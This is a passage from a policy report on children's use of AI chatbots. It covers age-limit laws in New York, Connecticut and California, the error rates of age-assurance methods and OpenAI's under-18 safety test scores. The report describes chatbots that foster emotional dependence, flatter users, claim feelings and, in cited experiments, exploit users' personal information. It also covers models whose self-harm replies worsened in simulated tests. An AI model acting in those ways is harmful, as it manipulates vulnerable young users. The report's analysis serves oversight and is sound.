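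Anthropic says it periodically audits these organisations. If one has a high violation rate and has not adopted the recommended safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them, and may suspend its account if it refuses or the rate stays high. Of these company policies, this one comes closest to making access depend on evidence. But Anthropic gets that evidence only after children are using the product, and it does not say what rate is too high. The conditions also do not require an organisation to test how the model treats children before launch or to publish what it learns afterwards.

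### Where the age limits come from

The age thresholds of 13 and 18 come from law, not from findings about how chatbots treat people. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13, and 18 is the usual age of majority. Age limits are simple and parents can understand them, but they do not change in response to evidence. If a new model fostered dependence twice as often as the last one, the same age groups could still use it.

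State laws could change this by requiring companies to produce evidence, but most of them regulate a chatbot's behaviour instead.

### New York's ban on listed features

New York has the broadest list of forbidden behaviour. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to generative AI systems that hold ongoing, adaptive conversations, which includes general assistants as well as companions. The law names twelve "unsafe" kinds of feature, which fall into five groups:

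- **False humanity:** suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions, or deceiving minors about its mechanical nature.
- **Relationships:** claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user or a position of authority, or simulating companionship in other ways that the attorney general specifies.
- **Influence:** expressing personal opinions or making emotional appeals, flattering the user, raising the user's emotions unprompted, or putting engagement above safety.
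- **Memory:** using health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.
- **Direct dangers:** promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; or producing sexually explicit material.

A company may offer these features only after checking that the user is not a minor, so an adult whose age has not been checked gets the same restrictions as a child. The company can accept a user's own statement that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either require no government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that most companion chatbot laws protect minors only when the company knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18.

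New York's law would prohibit much that an ordinary content filter misses. The chatbot in the first section expressed hurt on a student's behalf and promised always to listen. Its first reply would violate the law by claiming to have emotions. The law bans common ways of fostering dependence, but a colder chatbot with none of the listed features could still foster it by answering "that's fine" each time the student turned down an invitation.

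Some of the bans make it harder for a company to exploit what a child has confided, but they may also prevent a well-aligned model from helping. If a girl says on Monday that she has stopped eating and on Wednesday asks for a hard exercise routine, a chatbot that cannot use Monday's conversation may miss the danger. The ban on raising emotions unprompted could also stop a chatbot from asking a child who seems upset whether she is all right.

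Critics have focused on the law's wording. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum says it is "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". According to AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026), the industry group Tech:NYC warns that the law could restrict access to tutoring and homework help, while Common Sense Media calls it the strongest such bill in the country. Flattery will be especially hard to judge. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, even clinicians agreed only modestly with one another when they rated chatbot replies for concerning behaviour.

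New York does not require companies to test their chatbots or report results. The attorney general will run a website for complaints and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Complaints are more likely to reveal shocking messages than flattery, which people seldom complain about. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, most of the adolescents who had a preference chose the warmer chatbot.

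### Connecticut's test of capability

In Connecticut, by contrast, a company may not provide an AI companion to anyone under 18 if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions (DLA Piper, 2026). PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* says these include romantic interactions and encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating or unlawful drug use. The chatbot provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*, and cover any AI model that simulates human conversation in natural language.

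It is unclear what evidence would satisfy this test. Suppose a company runs 10,000 simulated conversations and finds one in which its chatbot encourages disordered eating. That failure rate might be far lower than its competitors', but the company now knows that its chatbot is capable of the behaviour. If it had run only 100 conversations, it would have had a 99% chance of finding no failures. Even 10,000 conversations without a failure would not prove that the chatbot is incapable of the behaviour, because the true failure rate could still be about three in 10,000.

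The legal test, read literally, could therefore exclude minors from nearly every general-purpose chatbot, because a determined user can usually provoke a bad reply. Courts might instead require a realistic likelihood of harm, and then the results of testing a chatbot would matter a great deal. Avoiding such testing may not protect a company, because a court may find a harm foreseeable even if the company never looked for it. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), a similar bill, would have barred companion chatbots "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, but the governor vetoed it.

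The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation if this materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The prohibited conduct is close to behavioural misalignment, and the ban protects some vulnerable adults as well as children. But proving that a chatbot distorted a child's behaviour would usually require a record of many conversations and some idea of how the child would have behaved otherwise.

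### Reasonable measures and crisis protocols

Most other state laws require companies to make an effort but not to achieve a particular result. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the laws that twelve states had passed by September, before New York's new one. Ten give minors extra protection, generally by requiring "reasonable measures" to block sexual content, limit manipulation and emotional dependence, and give parents some control. Most apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, though Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate ages in some circumstances.

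Many of the laws cover only chatbots with humanlike features that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology firms have pushed for wording that would exempt some of their main products.

All twelve laws require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to escalate their response to users in repeated or severe crisis. Oregon expects companies to use clinical expertise in deciding how the chatbot responds when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a hotline number. This is useful because a chatbot may handle the first such message well and later ones badly.

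A few laws refer to evidence without defining it. Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut uses the same phrase, along with "clinical best practices", and defines neither. A company could cite studies of a questionnaire that clinicians use, even though nobody has shown that it works on teenagers' chats. Starting in July 2027, California's earlier chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to report how many crisis referrals they issue each year. A rise could mean that more users were in danger, more people used the chatbot, or the company had become better at noticing users in danger.

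### California's assessments and audits

California now goes furthest in requiring companies to record evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires a company that admits minors to assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must:

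1. summarise the results of any evaluation of specified harms, including severe psychological harm;
2. describe the methods, and justify relying only on public benchmarks if the company ran no tests of its own;
3. name any child-safety experts who helped to develop new methods.

The company must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The law applies to updates as well as first launches, but it sets no maximum failure rate and does not require the assessment to include tests with real children. Psychological harm counts only if it would be severe and foreseeable for "a reasonable child". If courts take that to mean a typical child, a company could overlook behaviour that harms only children who are already depressed.

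Earlier drafts were stricter, according to official summaries carried by CalMatters (2026). One required companies to assess the likelihood of harm to children. A later one imposed a duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk to minors, which could have served as a rough threshold for admitting minors. Legislators removed both requirements, along with a yearly public report by the attorney general on the audits.

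Independent auditors must examine companies by January 2029 and every two years after that. They must also examine a company before it publicly releases a substantial modification if the risk assessment shows an increased danger to children. The auditors check whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and they describe the tests used to see whether its protections work. The company gives the attorney general a summary and posts a shorter one online, but the full report stays confidential. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which may include many makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

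Adam's Law requires companies to test their interfaces with representative samples of children and parents by 2028, and every two years after that, to see whether participants can find and use the safety features. Companies could also use these sessions to examine how the model talks to the children, but the law does not require it.

Several default settings limit how attached a child can become. Push notifications and memory of past conversations are off, and sessions are limited to one hour and daily use to two hours. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent chatbot behavior such as excessive flattery, simulated romance and encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

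A company can avoid most of this by excluding minors. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the company then only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Minors who get past the check will use a product that nobody was required to assess for use by minors. The law also lets a company skip age checks if it gives every user the children's protections. That avoids the problem of false ages, but the company then cannot compare minors with adults. The wording may also exempt such a company from the assessment and audit, because those duties apply to operators that allow children "once age has been determined".

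### Congress

No federal law yet sets common rules for minors' use of chatbots. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives approved a set of bills in June. In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some dealing with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* notes that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

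Senators have also introduced separate bills on chatbots. The SAFE KIDS Act would create a federal framework for safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Another bill would ban romantic interactions with children and require safeguards for parents (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

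Companies face a growing number of state rules. ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills by August and warned that a patchwork would complicate compliance without doing much to protect children. The differences could at least let researchers compare similar children in different states, but only if somebody collects comparable data in each.

### Whether a supervised trial would be lawful

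An invited trial with minors could supply evidence that none of these laws requires, but some of them would restrict it.

| Law | Evidence it requires | Effect on a supervised trial with minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | None | Bars any trial that gives minors the listed features |
| Connecticut | A protocol using "evidence-based methods" to detect crises | Bars a chatbot foreseeably capable of the listed harms, unless an exception applies |
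| California, Adam's Law | Risk assessments, audits, and interface tests with children | Allows a trial with safeguards; parents can change some settings |
| Most other state companion laws | Mainly crisis protocols | Generally allow a trial with reasonable protections |

New York's law has no exemption for studies with minors, even those with an ethics board's approval, a parent's permission and the child's assent. It exempts chatbots made solely for "research or technical assistance", but these are tools that help a user with such work and cannot discuss anything else. Researchers in New York could compare a compliant chatbot with no chatbot, but could not randomly assign teenagers to a warm or a plain chatbot to test whether warmth leads to dependence.

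Paediatric research rules would also forbid giving healthy children a chatbot that seemed likely to do them serious harm. But those rules depend on the amount of risk, so a review board might approve an hour with a mildly flattering chatbot while a researcher watches. New York treats that hour the same as months of unsupervised use. Even a trial of a compliant chatbot carries some legal risk, because the researchers' records will document a violation if the model occasionally flatters a participant.

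Under Connecticut's test, a company may need to show that harmful interactions are not foreseeable before it can offer a chatbot to minors, but a trial with minors is one of the best ways to find out how the chatbot treats them. Simulated conversations can provide some of that evidence beforehand, but not evidence of how children fare over several months.

California leaves more room for experiments because parents can change the default settings. Researchers could recruit willing families and randomly choose which of them turn memory on. That would test whether a chatbot that remembers what a child confides makes the child more dependent on it. New York's ban is based on the assumption that it does. The company would still have to assess the risks first and take reasonable measures against the behaviours on California's list. It would also need to be careful with the transcripts, because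 Adam's Law allows companies to use children's personal information to protect users' safety but does not mention sharing it for general research.

Where a trial with minors is illegal, researchers could start with 18- and 19-year-olds, since none of these state laws treats them as children. They are an imperfect substitute, but the antidepressant trials suggest that the responses of very young adults can be a useful guide to how adolescents respond.

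## How services estimate age and how often they are wrong

The company policies and laws in the previous section mostly sort users by age, so they depend on services knowing their users' ages. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age, from asking for a birth date to examining a passport. A check can mistakenly treat a minor as an adult (a missed minor) or an adult as a minor (a wrongly flagged adult). Stricter checks usually miss fewer minors but wrongly flag more adults.

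The table lists the main methods, starting with the least intrusive.

| Method | What it collects | How a minor can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated age | A birth date | Enter a false one |
| App-store signal | An age or age range held by the store | Use a parent's account, or open the service in a web browser |
| Age prediction | Records of how and when someone uses the account | Register as an adult, which in recent tests was enough |
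| Facial estimation | A selfie or short video | Show the camera an older person, or feed it a fake video |
| Identity document | Name, birth date and photograph, often with a matching selfie | Borrow or forge a document, or have an adult do the check |

### Stated age and app-store signals

Asking users their age barely intrudes on their privacy, but it identifies only minors who tell the truth. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) opened accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19, and ChatGPT never asked them to prove their age. OpenAI also requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission but does not verify it at sign-up.

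Many children under 13 already use chatbots, but some will have used a parent's account or a product open to younger children, so not all of them lied about their age. A stated age is more trustworthy when it is low, because few adults have a reason to claim to be 14.

Anthropic already uses age signals from app stores in some American states. With these signals, an app's developer doesn't have to handle proof of age, but they can't be more accurate than the store's own check. They also describe the owner of the store account, who may not be the person using the phone.

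### Age prediction

Age prediction infers age from behaviour. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age checks, examined this approach in a trial funded by the Australian government. Its report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E Age Inference* (2025), describes three steps: find a fact about a user, confirm that it belongs to that user, and draw a conclusion about age. For example, someone on the Australian electoral roll is probably at least 18. A chatbot company usually has weaker evidence. The report gives the example of inferring from preteen slang that a user is under 12, which it labels "low confidence". The trial assessed these systems only from documents and interviews and recorded the accuracy that providers claimed, so it offers no measured error rate.

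OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics of conversation.

The prediction can change, so ChatGPT may move an adult into the teenage mode after months of ordinary use. OpenAI then emails the user, who can keep using the account or appeal through Persona, an outside identity company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the protections and stops running age prediction on the account. This prevents repeated mistakes about adults, but it would also exempt a teenager who passed the check with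 an older brother's selfie.

The best-known error rate for this classifier is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises an early 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. The same article puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week. No newer error rate seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier has improved.

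It is also unclear whether the 12% covers all minors or only those who gave a false age. If four in five minors state their age honestly and OpenAI classifies all of them correctly, an overall miss rate of 12% would mean that it misses 60% of those who lie.

Tests published in October 2026 suggest that the classifier does badly with minors who register as adults. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute posed as 13-year-olds for a week on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, holding more than 160 chats during and after school hours. ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that the user was 13, but the system that sets an account's mode did not switch any account to the teenage mode, and OpenAI never asked for proof of age. A parent who saw such a reply might reasonably assume that the protections were on.

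A few accounts cannot establish an error rate. If there were five, for example, the true share of such accounts that ChatGPT would switch to the teenage protections within a week could still be as high as 45%. The classifier may need more than a week of history. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy of applying those protections whenever it is unsure of a user's age.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adult subscribers stuck in the teenage mode, but gives no error rate. According to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, adults on some plans may see advertisements and teenagers do not, so OpenAI has a financial reason to prefer missing minors to wrongly flagging adults.

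### Facial estimation

Researchers know more about the errors of facial estimation, because they can test it on photographs of people of known age. The user takes a selfie, a model estimates age from features such as skin texture and bone structure, and the service compares the estimate with a threshold. The service does not need the user's name, and most providers in the Australian trial deleted the image after the estimate or never sent it from the user's device.

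Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports about 28,000 facial tests, most of them on school students. The best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. Errors of that size matter most close to a threshold, as the combined results for several providers show:

| True age | Passed a check for 13 and over | Passed a check for 16 and over |
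|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (all under-13s) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

The check for 13 and over admitted most 12-year-olds and rejected about a quarter of 13-year-olds. The figures for 16 and over leave out two providers that did consistently badly. The rejection rates for 16- and 17-year-olds are also uncertain, because the trial's text gives 8.5% and 2.6% while its table gives 13.9% and 8.7%.

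The same problem arises at 18. The trial found an average error of about 2.2 years for 16- and 17-year-olds. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the true age, about four in ten people aged seventeen and a half would appear to be 18 or over.

Services can reduce this error by adding a buffer. A service for adults might accept anyone who looks at least 21, refuse anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone in between for other proof. A stricter version, Challenge 25, asks for proof from anyone who looks younger than 25. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public benchmark that includes this test. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the best algorithm had a false positive rate of 1.7%, meaning it wrongly passed about one in 60 under-age people. Under Challenge 25, most adults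 aged 18 to 24 have to prove their age another way.

Accuracy also depends on the algorithm, the photograph and the person. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about 11 million photographs from visa offices, police, border crossings and immigration offices. NIST updates it as developers submit new algorithms. Among people aged 18 to 24 in the immigration photographs, one algorithm was wrong by 2.3 years on average and another by 5.9. A third had an average error of 2.8 years on police mugshots but 10.5 on visa photographs. A company therefore cannot assume that a supplier's benchmark result will hold for teenagers' selfies. The benchmark also did not test disguises or cosmetics, which children trying to pass as adults might use.

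Age estimates are less accurate for some groups than for others. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reports average errors for people aged 14 to 30 ranging from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. Biometric Update reports that such gaps are narrowing in newer algorithms. In the Australian trial, the average error was 2.6 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.0 years for those with the darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged this acceptable under a rule that allows differences of up to 20%.

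However, an average error does not show whether the system tends to guess too old, which leaves a child without protection, or too young, which inconveniences an adult. The same trial reported more false positives among users with darker skin, which would mean that dark-skinned teenagers are more likely to get the adult product. It also tested too few First Nations people to show how well the systems work for them.

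Persona, which handles OpenAI's appeals, took part in the Australian trial, where its average error ranged from 0.9 to 3.3 years across groups. If a selfie alone decided an appeal, some 19-year-olds could therefore fail and some 17-year-olds could pass.

### Identity documents

An identity document gives an exact birth date, so a service can tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Persona reads the date and compares the photograph with a live selfie, which makes a borrowed document harder to use. Users may cover the document's number, but not their name, birth date or photograph. The remaining errors come from forgeries, failed face matches and adults who complete the check on a child's behalf. These errors are hard to count because successful forgeries go unrecorded.

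Documents are better at proving that someone is an adult than that someone is a child. According to the Australian trial, younger people, recent migrants and First Nations people are less likely to have official identification. If a service relies on documents, the group it treats as teenagers will be everyone who has not proved that they are an adult. That may be good enough for applying protections, but it does not separate 16-year-olds from 13-year-olds, which a company would need to do to open a product to the older group first.

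### What misclassification does to the evidence

These errors also affect what a company can learn by comparing minors with adults. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users who are minors and 900 million who are adults, and that its classifier misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The 12% is the reported figure for OpenAI, and the 5% is invented. Then:

- 12 million minors get the adult version, and 88 million get the teenage mode.
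- 45 million adults also get the teenage mode, so about a third of the 133 million flagged accounts belong to adults.

Now suppose that something harmful happens in 10 of every 10,000 conversations with minors and 2 of every 10,000 with adults, whichever version they use, and that everyone talks equally often. The company can compare only the groups its classifier has labelled:

rate in the flagged group = (88 × 10 + 45 × 2) ÷ 133 ≈ 7.3

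rate in the adult group = (12 × 10 + 855 × 2) ÷ 867 ≈ 2.1

The true gap is 8 per 10,000, but the company measures about 5.2. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (share of minors in the flagged group − share of minors in the adult group)

The table shows how the measured gap changes with the two error rates.

| Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors on the adult version | Adults among flagged accounts | Measured gap (true gap 8) |
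|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5% | 12 million | 34% | 5.2 |
| 6% | 5% | 6 million | 32% | 5.4 |
| 12% | 1% | 12 million | 9% | 7.2 |
| 6% | 10% | 6 million | 49% | 4.0 |

Halving the number of missed minors protects six million children but barely improves the comparison. Flagging fewer adults as minors improves it greatly, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If the company makes its classifier stricter, as in the last row, it protects more children but learns less about how the model treats them.

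Harm to minors misclassified as adults is also hard to detect in the results. Suppose they come to harm three times as often as other minors, at 30 per 10,000, because the adult version lacks the teenage protections. The rate in the adult group would rise only from 2.1 to 2.4 per 10,000, which a company could easily mistake for ordinary variation or the effect of an update.

A company that knew the share of minors in each group could correct the measured gap by dividing it by the difference between the two shares. But this assumes that missed minors resemble the ones the classifier catches, and they probably don't, since some lied about their age to avoid restrictions. A simpler remedy is to limit the comparison to users who say they are minors and adults who have verified their age. Both labels are fairly reliable, but this leaves out teenagers who lied, and they may be most at risk.

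### Why there is no similar check for illness, crisis or isolation

Age is easier to check than whether someone is in crisis or isolated. Everyone has a true age, it changes at a known rate, and governments record it, so testers can measure how often a method is wrong. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a minor can prove their age with a passport. No equivalent document can show that a person isn't lonely, there is no agreed point at which someone who spends a lot of time alone becomes isolated, and a crisis may begin overnight and end within days.

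Crises are harder still to detect because they are rare. Suppose 1% of users are in crisis in a given week, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Only about 15% of the users it flags would be in crisis. Offering them all a helpline number might do little harm, but placing them all in a restricted mode would be hard to defend. Most people in a study of the flagged group would also not be in crisis.

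OpenAI looks for signs of crisis when it decides whether to alert a linked parent. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this on more than a dozen new linked accounts, in conversations of up to an hour that explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of the conversations triggered an alert. OpenAI told the institute that alerts start only about three hours after accounts are linked, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that.

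Better detection would greatly reduce users' privacy. A company would have to analyse everyone's conversations for signs of illness or loneliness, and would hold guesses about the health of people who had never mentioned it. Users could not easily find or correct a wrong guess. The guesses could also be dangerous if the model received them, since chatbots exploited such information in experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues.

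A service can avoid much of this by responding to signs of crisis within a conversation and then discarding the inference. The user may get help without being permanently labeled as vulnerable. But the company has no lasting record of who was vulnerable, so it cannot later check whether its model treated those people worse.

### Privacy objections to age checks

A service cannot identify minors without also checking adults. In the example above, 45 million adults would have to send a selfie or an identity document to get the adult version back. TechRadar quotes a Reddit user who called the feature a "great way to force people to upload selfies". OpenAI says that users can stay in the teenage mode without verifying, that Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, and that OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age.

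Those limits address much of the objection, but users have to trust two companies to keep to them, and seven days is long when many providers in the Australian trial deleted data immediately. Providers may also face pressure to keep more data. Biometric Update quotes a finding from the trial that some were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace a person's age check, which could lead to unnecessary retention and a greater risk of breaches. Keeping data can also improve accuracy. Hanaoka found that giving one algorithm an earlier photograph of the same person at a known age cut its average error from 3.0 years to 2.0, but a service would have to store photographs to get this gain.

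Age prediction requires no upload, but the Age Check Certification Scheme warns that continuous inference across a platform can turn into profiling, and that companies may reuse its conclusions for other purposes. It considers a single inference at the moment of risk better for privacy, with the raw signals discarded afterward. OpenAI's system is closer to continuous inference because it follows an account over time. It arguably collects little new data, since OpenAI already holds these records to run the service, but it does create a new guess about each user. Users can opt out by verifying with Persona, where that option is available, but this requires people who object to being profiled to hand over a selfie or a document.

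Critics also question the evidence that age checks work. The Australian Government said its trial showed that age assurance is effective, practical and achievable, though it acknowledged that no single method suits every case. John Pane, who chairs the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia (2025), resigned from the advisory board over the trial's preliminary report and press release, and the group says the evidence contradicted some of the report's claims. The trial's figures support the government's conclusion where a service can use a wide age buffer and a second check for people inside it, but they support the critics where a service must separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds by their faces.

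Studying how a model treats children conflicts less with privacy than protecting them does. A service must estimate every user's age to protect every child by age, but it needs accurate ages for only a sample of users to learn how its model treats children. It could ask a few thousand randomly chosen users to verify their age, with their agreement and a parent's where needed, and use the results to estimate how many minors are in each labelled group. Some users would refuse, and those who had lied about their age would be the most likely to, so the estimate of missed minors would be too low.

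## Testing a model for minors before they are admitted

A company can learn something about how its model treats minors before it admits any, by testing the model with prepared messages, simulated users and adults. Knowing every user's age would not give it this information. An ethics board reviewing a drug study first asks whether the study needs children at all, and these tests let a chatbot company begin to answer the same question.

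| Method | What it is good at detecting | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts from difficult real cases | Known failures, and whether a new version repeats them | Harm that builds up over a conversation |
| Long conversations with simulated users | Replies that get worse as a conversation goes on | Failures that only a real child's messages would set off |
| Adult testers posing as teenagers | Faults in the whole product, such as parental alerts that never arrive | Rare failures, because people can hold few conversations |
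| Review by clinicians and child-safety workers | Replies that break no rule but leave a child worse off | Failures outside the sample they read |

All four methods test the chatbot's behaviour, not its effects on children over time.

### Fixed prompts

A tester can send the same set of prompts to every version of a model, so any difference in the replies comes from the model or from chance. OpenAI takes its prompts from difficult ChatGPT conversations. A language model grades the final reply in each conversation against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that pass.

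In October 2025 OpenAI introduced two tests, one for replies that encourage emotional reliance on ChatGPT and one for replies to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts raised the score on the first test from 0.507 to 0.976 and on the second from 0.273 to 0.926.

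Failures on the two tests therefore fell by 95% and 90%, while OpenAI estimated that poor responses fell by only 65% to 80%. The tests probably overstate the improvement. OpenAI had built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score low, and the company was working on those same problems for the update. The scores are good evidence that OpenAI fixed failures it knew about, but weaker evidence about failures nobody had found.

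### OpenAI's first under-18 scores

OpenAI first published results for its stricter rules for teenagers in *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), the system card for an update to ChatGPT. Its table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant.

| Under-18 test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 |
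| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 |

OpenAI's written description of the tests leaves out emotional reliance, but the results include it.

Failures on eating disorders fell by almost half, yet OpenAI reports that none of the differences was statistically significant. This gives a rough idea of how small the tests were. If each model answered n independent examples, a difference between the scores p₁ and p₂ is significant by the usual standard only if it exceeds

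1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

A gain of 0.173 would pass that threshold with about 50 examples, so the eating-disorder test probably had fewer. It could have had up to about 90 if OpenAI used a stricter threshold to account for comparing six categories at once.

If the emotional reliance test was also that small, it could detect only large differences. With 50 examples, the observed fall of 1.6 percentage points is compatible with anything from a true fall of 12 points to a true rise of 8. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore not show that the models behave alike. Most of the individual antidepressant trials had the same weakness. OpenAI would need about 330 independent examples for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 6.3%, and about 4,000 to have the same chance of detecting a change of 1.6 points.

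OpenAI chose unusually hard examples, so the scores do not measure how often harm occurs in use, as the company warns. A score of 0.808 does not mean that one in five of teenagers' conversations about food goes badly. Converting the score into a rate would require knowing how often teenagers write such messages. The table also compares two models under the same rules for teenagers, so it cannot show how much those rules improve on the adult version.

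### When simulated and real users disagree

The same card reports tests in which a language model plays a user in distress and responds to the chatbot's replies. A grader checks every reply, and the score is the share that complies with policy. On self-harm, the score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, so the share of replies that violated policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI judged this decline statistically significant.

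The score counts individual replies, so it understates the share of conversations that go wrong. If each conversation had ten replies and failures were independent, 29% of conversations with the old model and 65% with the new one would contain at least one bad reply. Failures probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures.

OpenAI also ran online experiments with real users and saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. There are several possible explanations:

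- Real users may seldom write like the simulated ones, which OpenAI made deliberately adversarial.
- The online experiments may have included too few difficult conversations to reveal the problem.
- Other safeguards in the product may have stopped bad replies that the model produces when tested alone.
- OpenAI may have detected bad replies differently in the two settings. The automatic grader could be too strict, or the online measure could miss subtle failures.
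- The new model's style may have led simulated users into harder subjects, where the old model would have failed too.

The second explanation needs no unusual assumptions. Suppose each model has a million conversations with real users, including 1,000 about self-harm, and that 50 of those 1,000 are as hard as the simulated ones. Suppose also that both models fail in 0.5% of the easier 950, while the old model fails in 3.3% of the hard ones and the new model in 9.9%. The old model would then fail in about six conversations about self-harm and the new one in about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

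The score of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model released the same day, also fell, to 0.911, so chance is a less likely explanation for the simulated result. Scores on the fixed self-harm prompts barely moved, which suggests a weakness specific to long conversations. The decline is also measured against an unusually good predecessor, since the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored only 0.852.

OpenAI could narrow down the explanations by repeating the simulated test with all safeguards on, counting the self-harm conversations in its online experiments, and asking clinicians to grade the failed replies without knowing which model wrote them. Until a company has done this, it should give the simulated result more weight than the online one when deciding whether to admit minors, because an online experiment mostly measures how the model treats adults who are not in crisis.

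Emotional reliance deserves the same attention because it is the category closest to behavioural misalignment. Both new models scored lower on it than the June version, with fixed prompts and with simulated users. OpenAI did not find these declines significant, and the four comparisons share a baseline, so they are only a warning.

### Results for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model released in September, scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six under-18 tests and all three tests with simulated users. OpenAI had made teenage safety part of Astra's post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when developers shape how it behaves.

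Two cheaper models followed later that month. GPT-6 Sol scored higher than its predecessor on all six under-18 tests and GPT-6 Luna on five, but neither differed significantly from its predecessor in tests with simulated users, so it is unclear whether they regained what the August models had lost on self-harm. Good results for a company's best model may not carry over to the cheaper models that many teenagers will use.

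Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and updated both models 15 days later. The card for the updated models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again has an under-18 section and adds a test called MentalHealthBench.

### A comparison of companion apps and general chatbots

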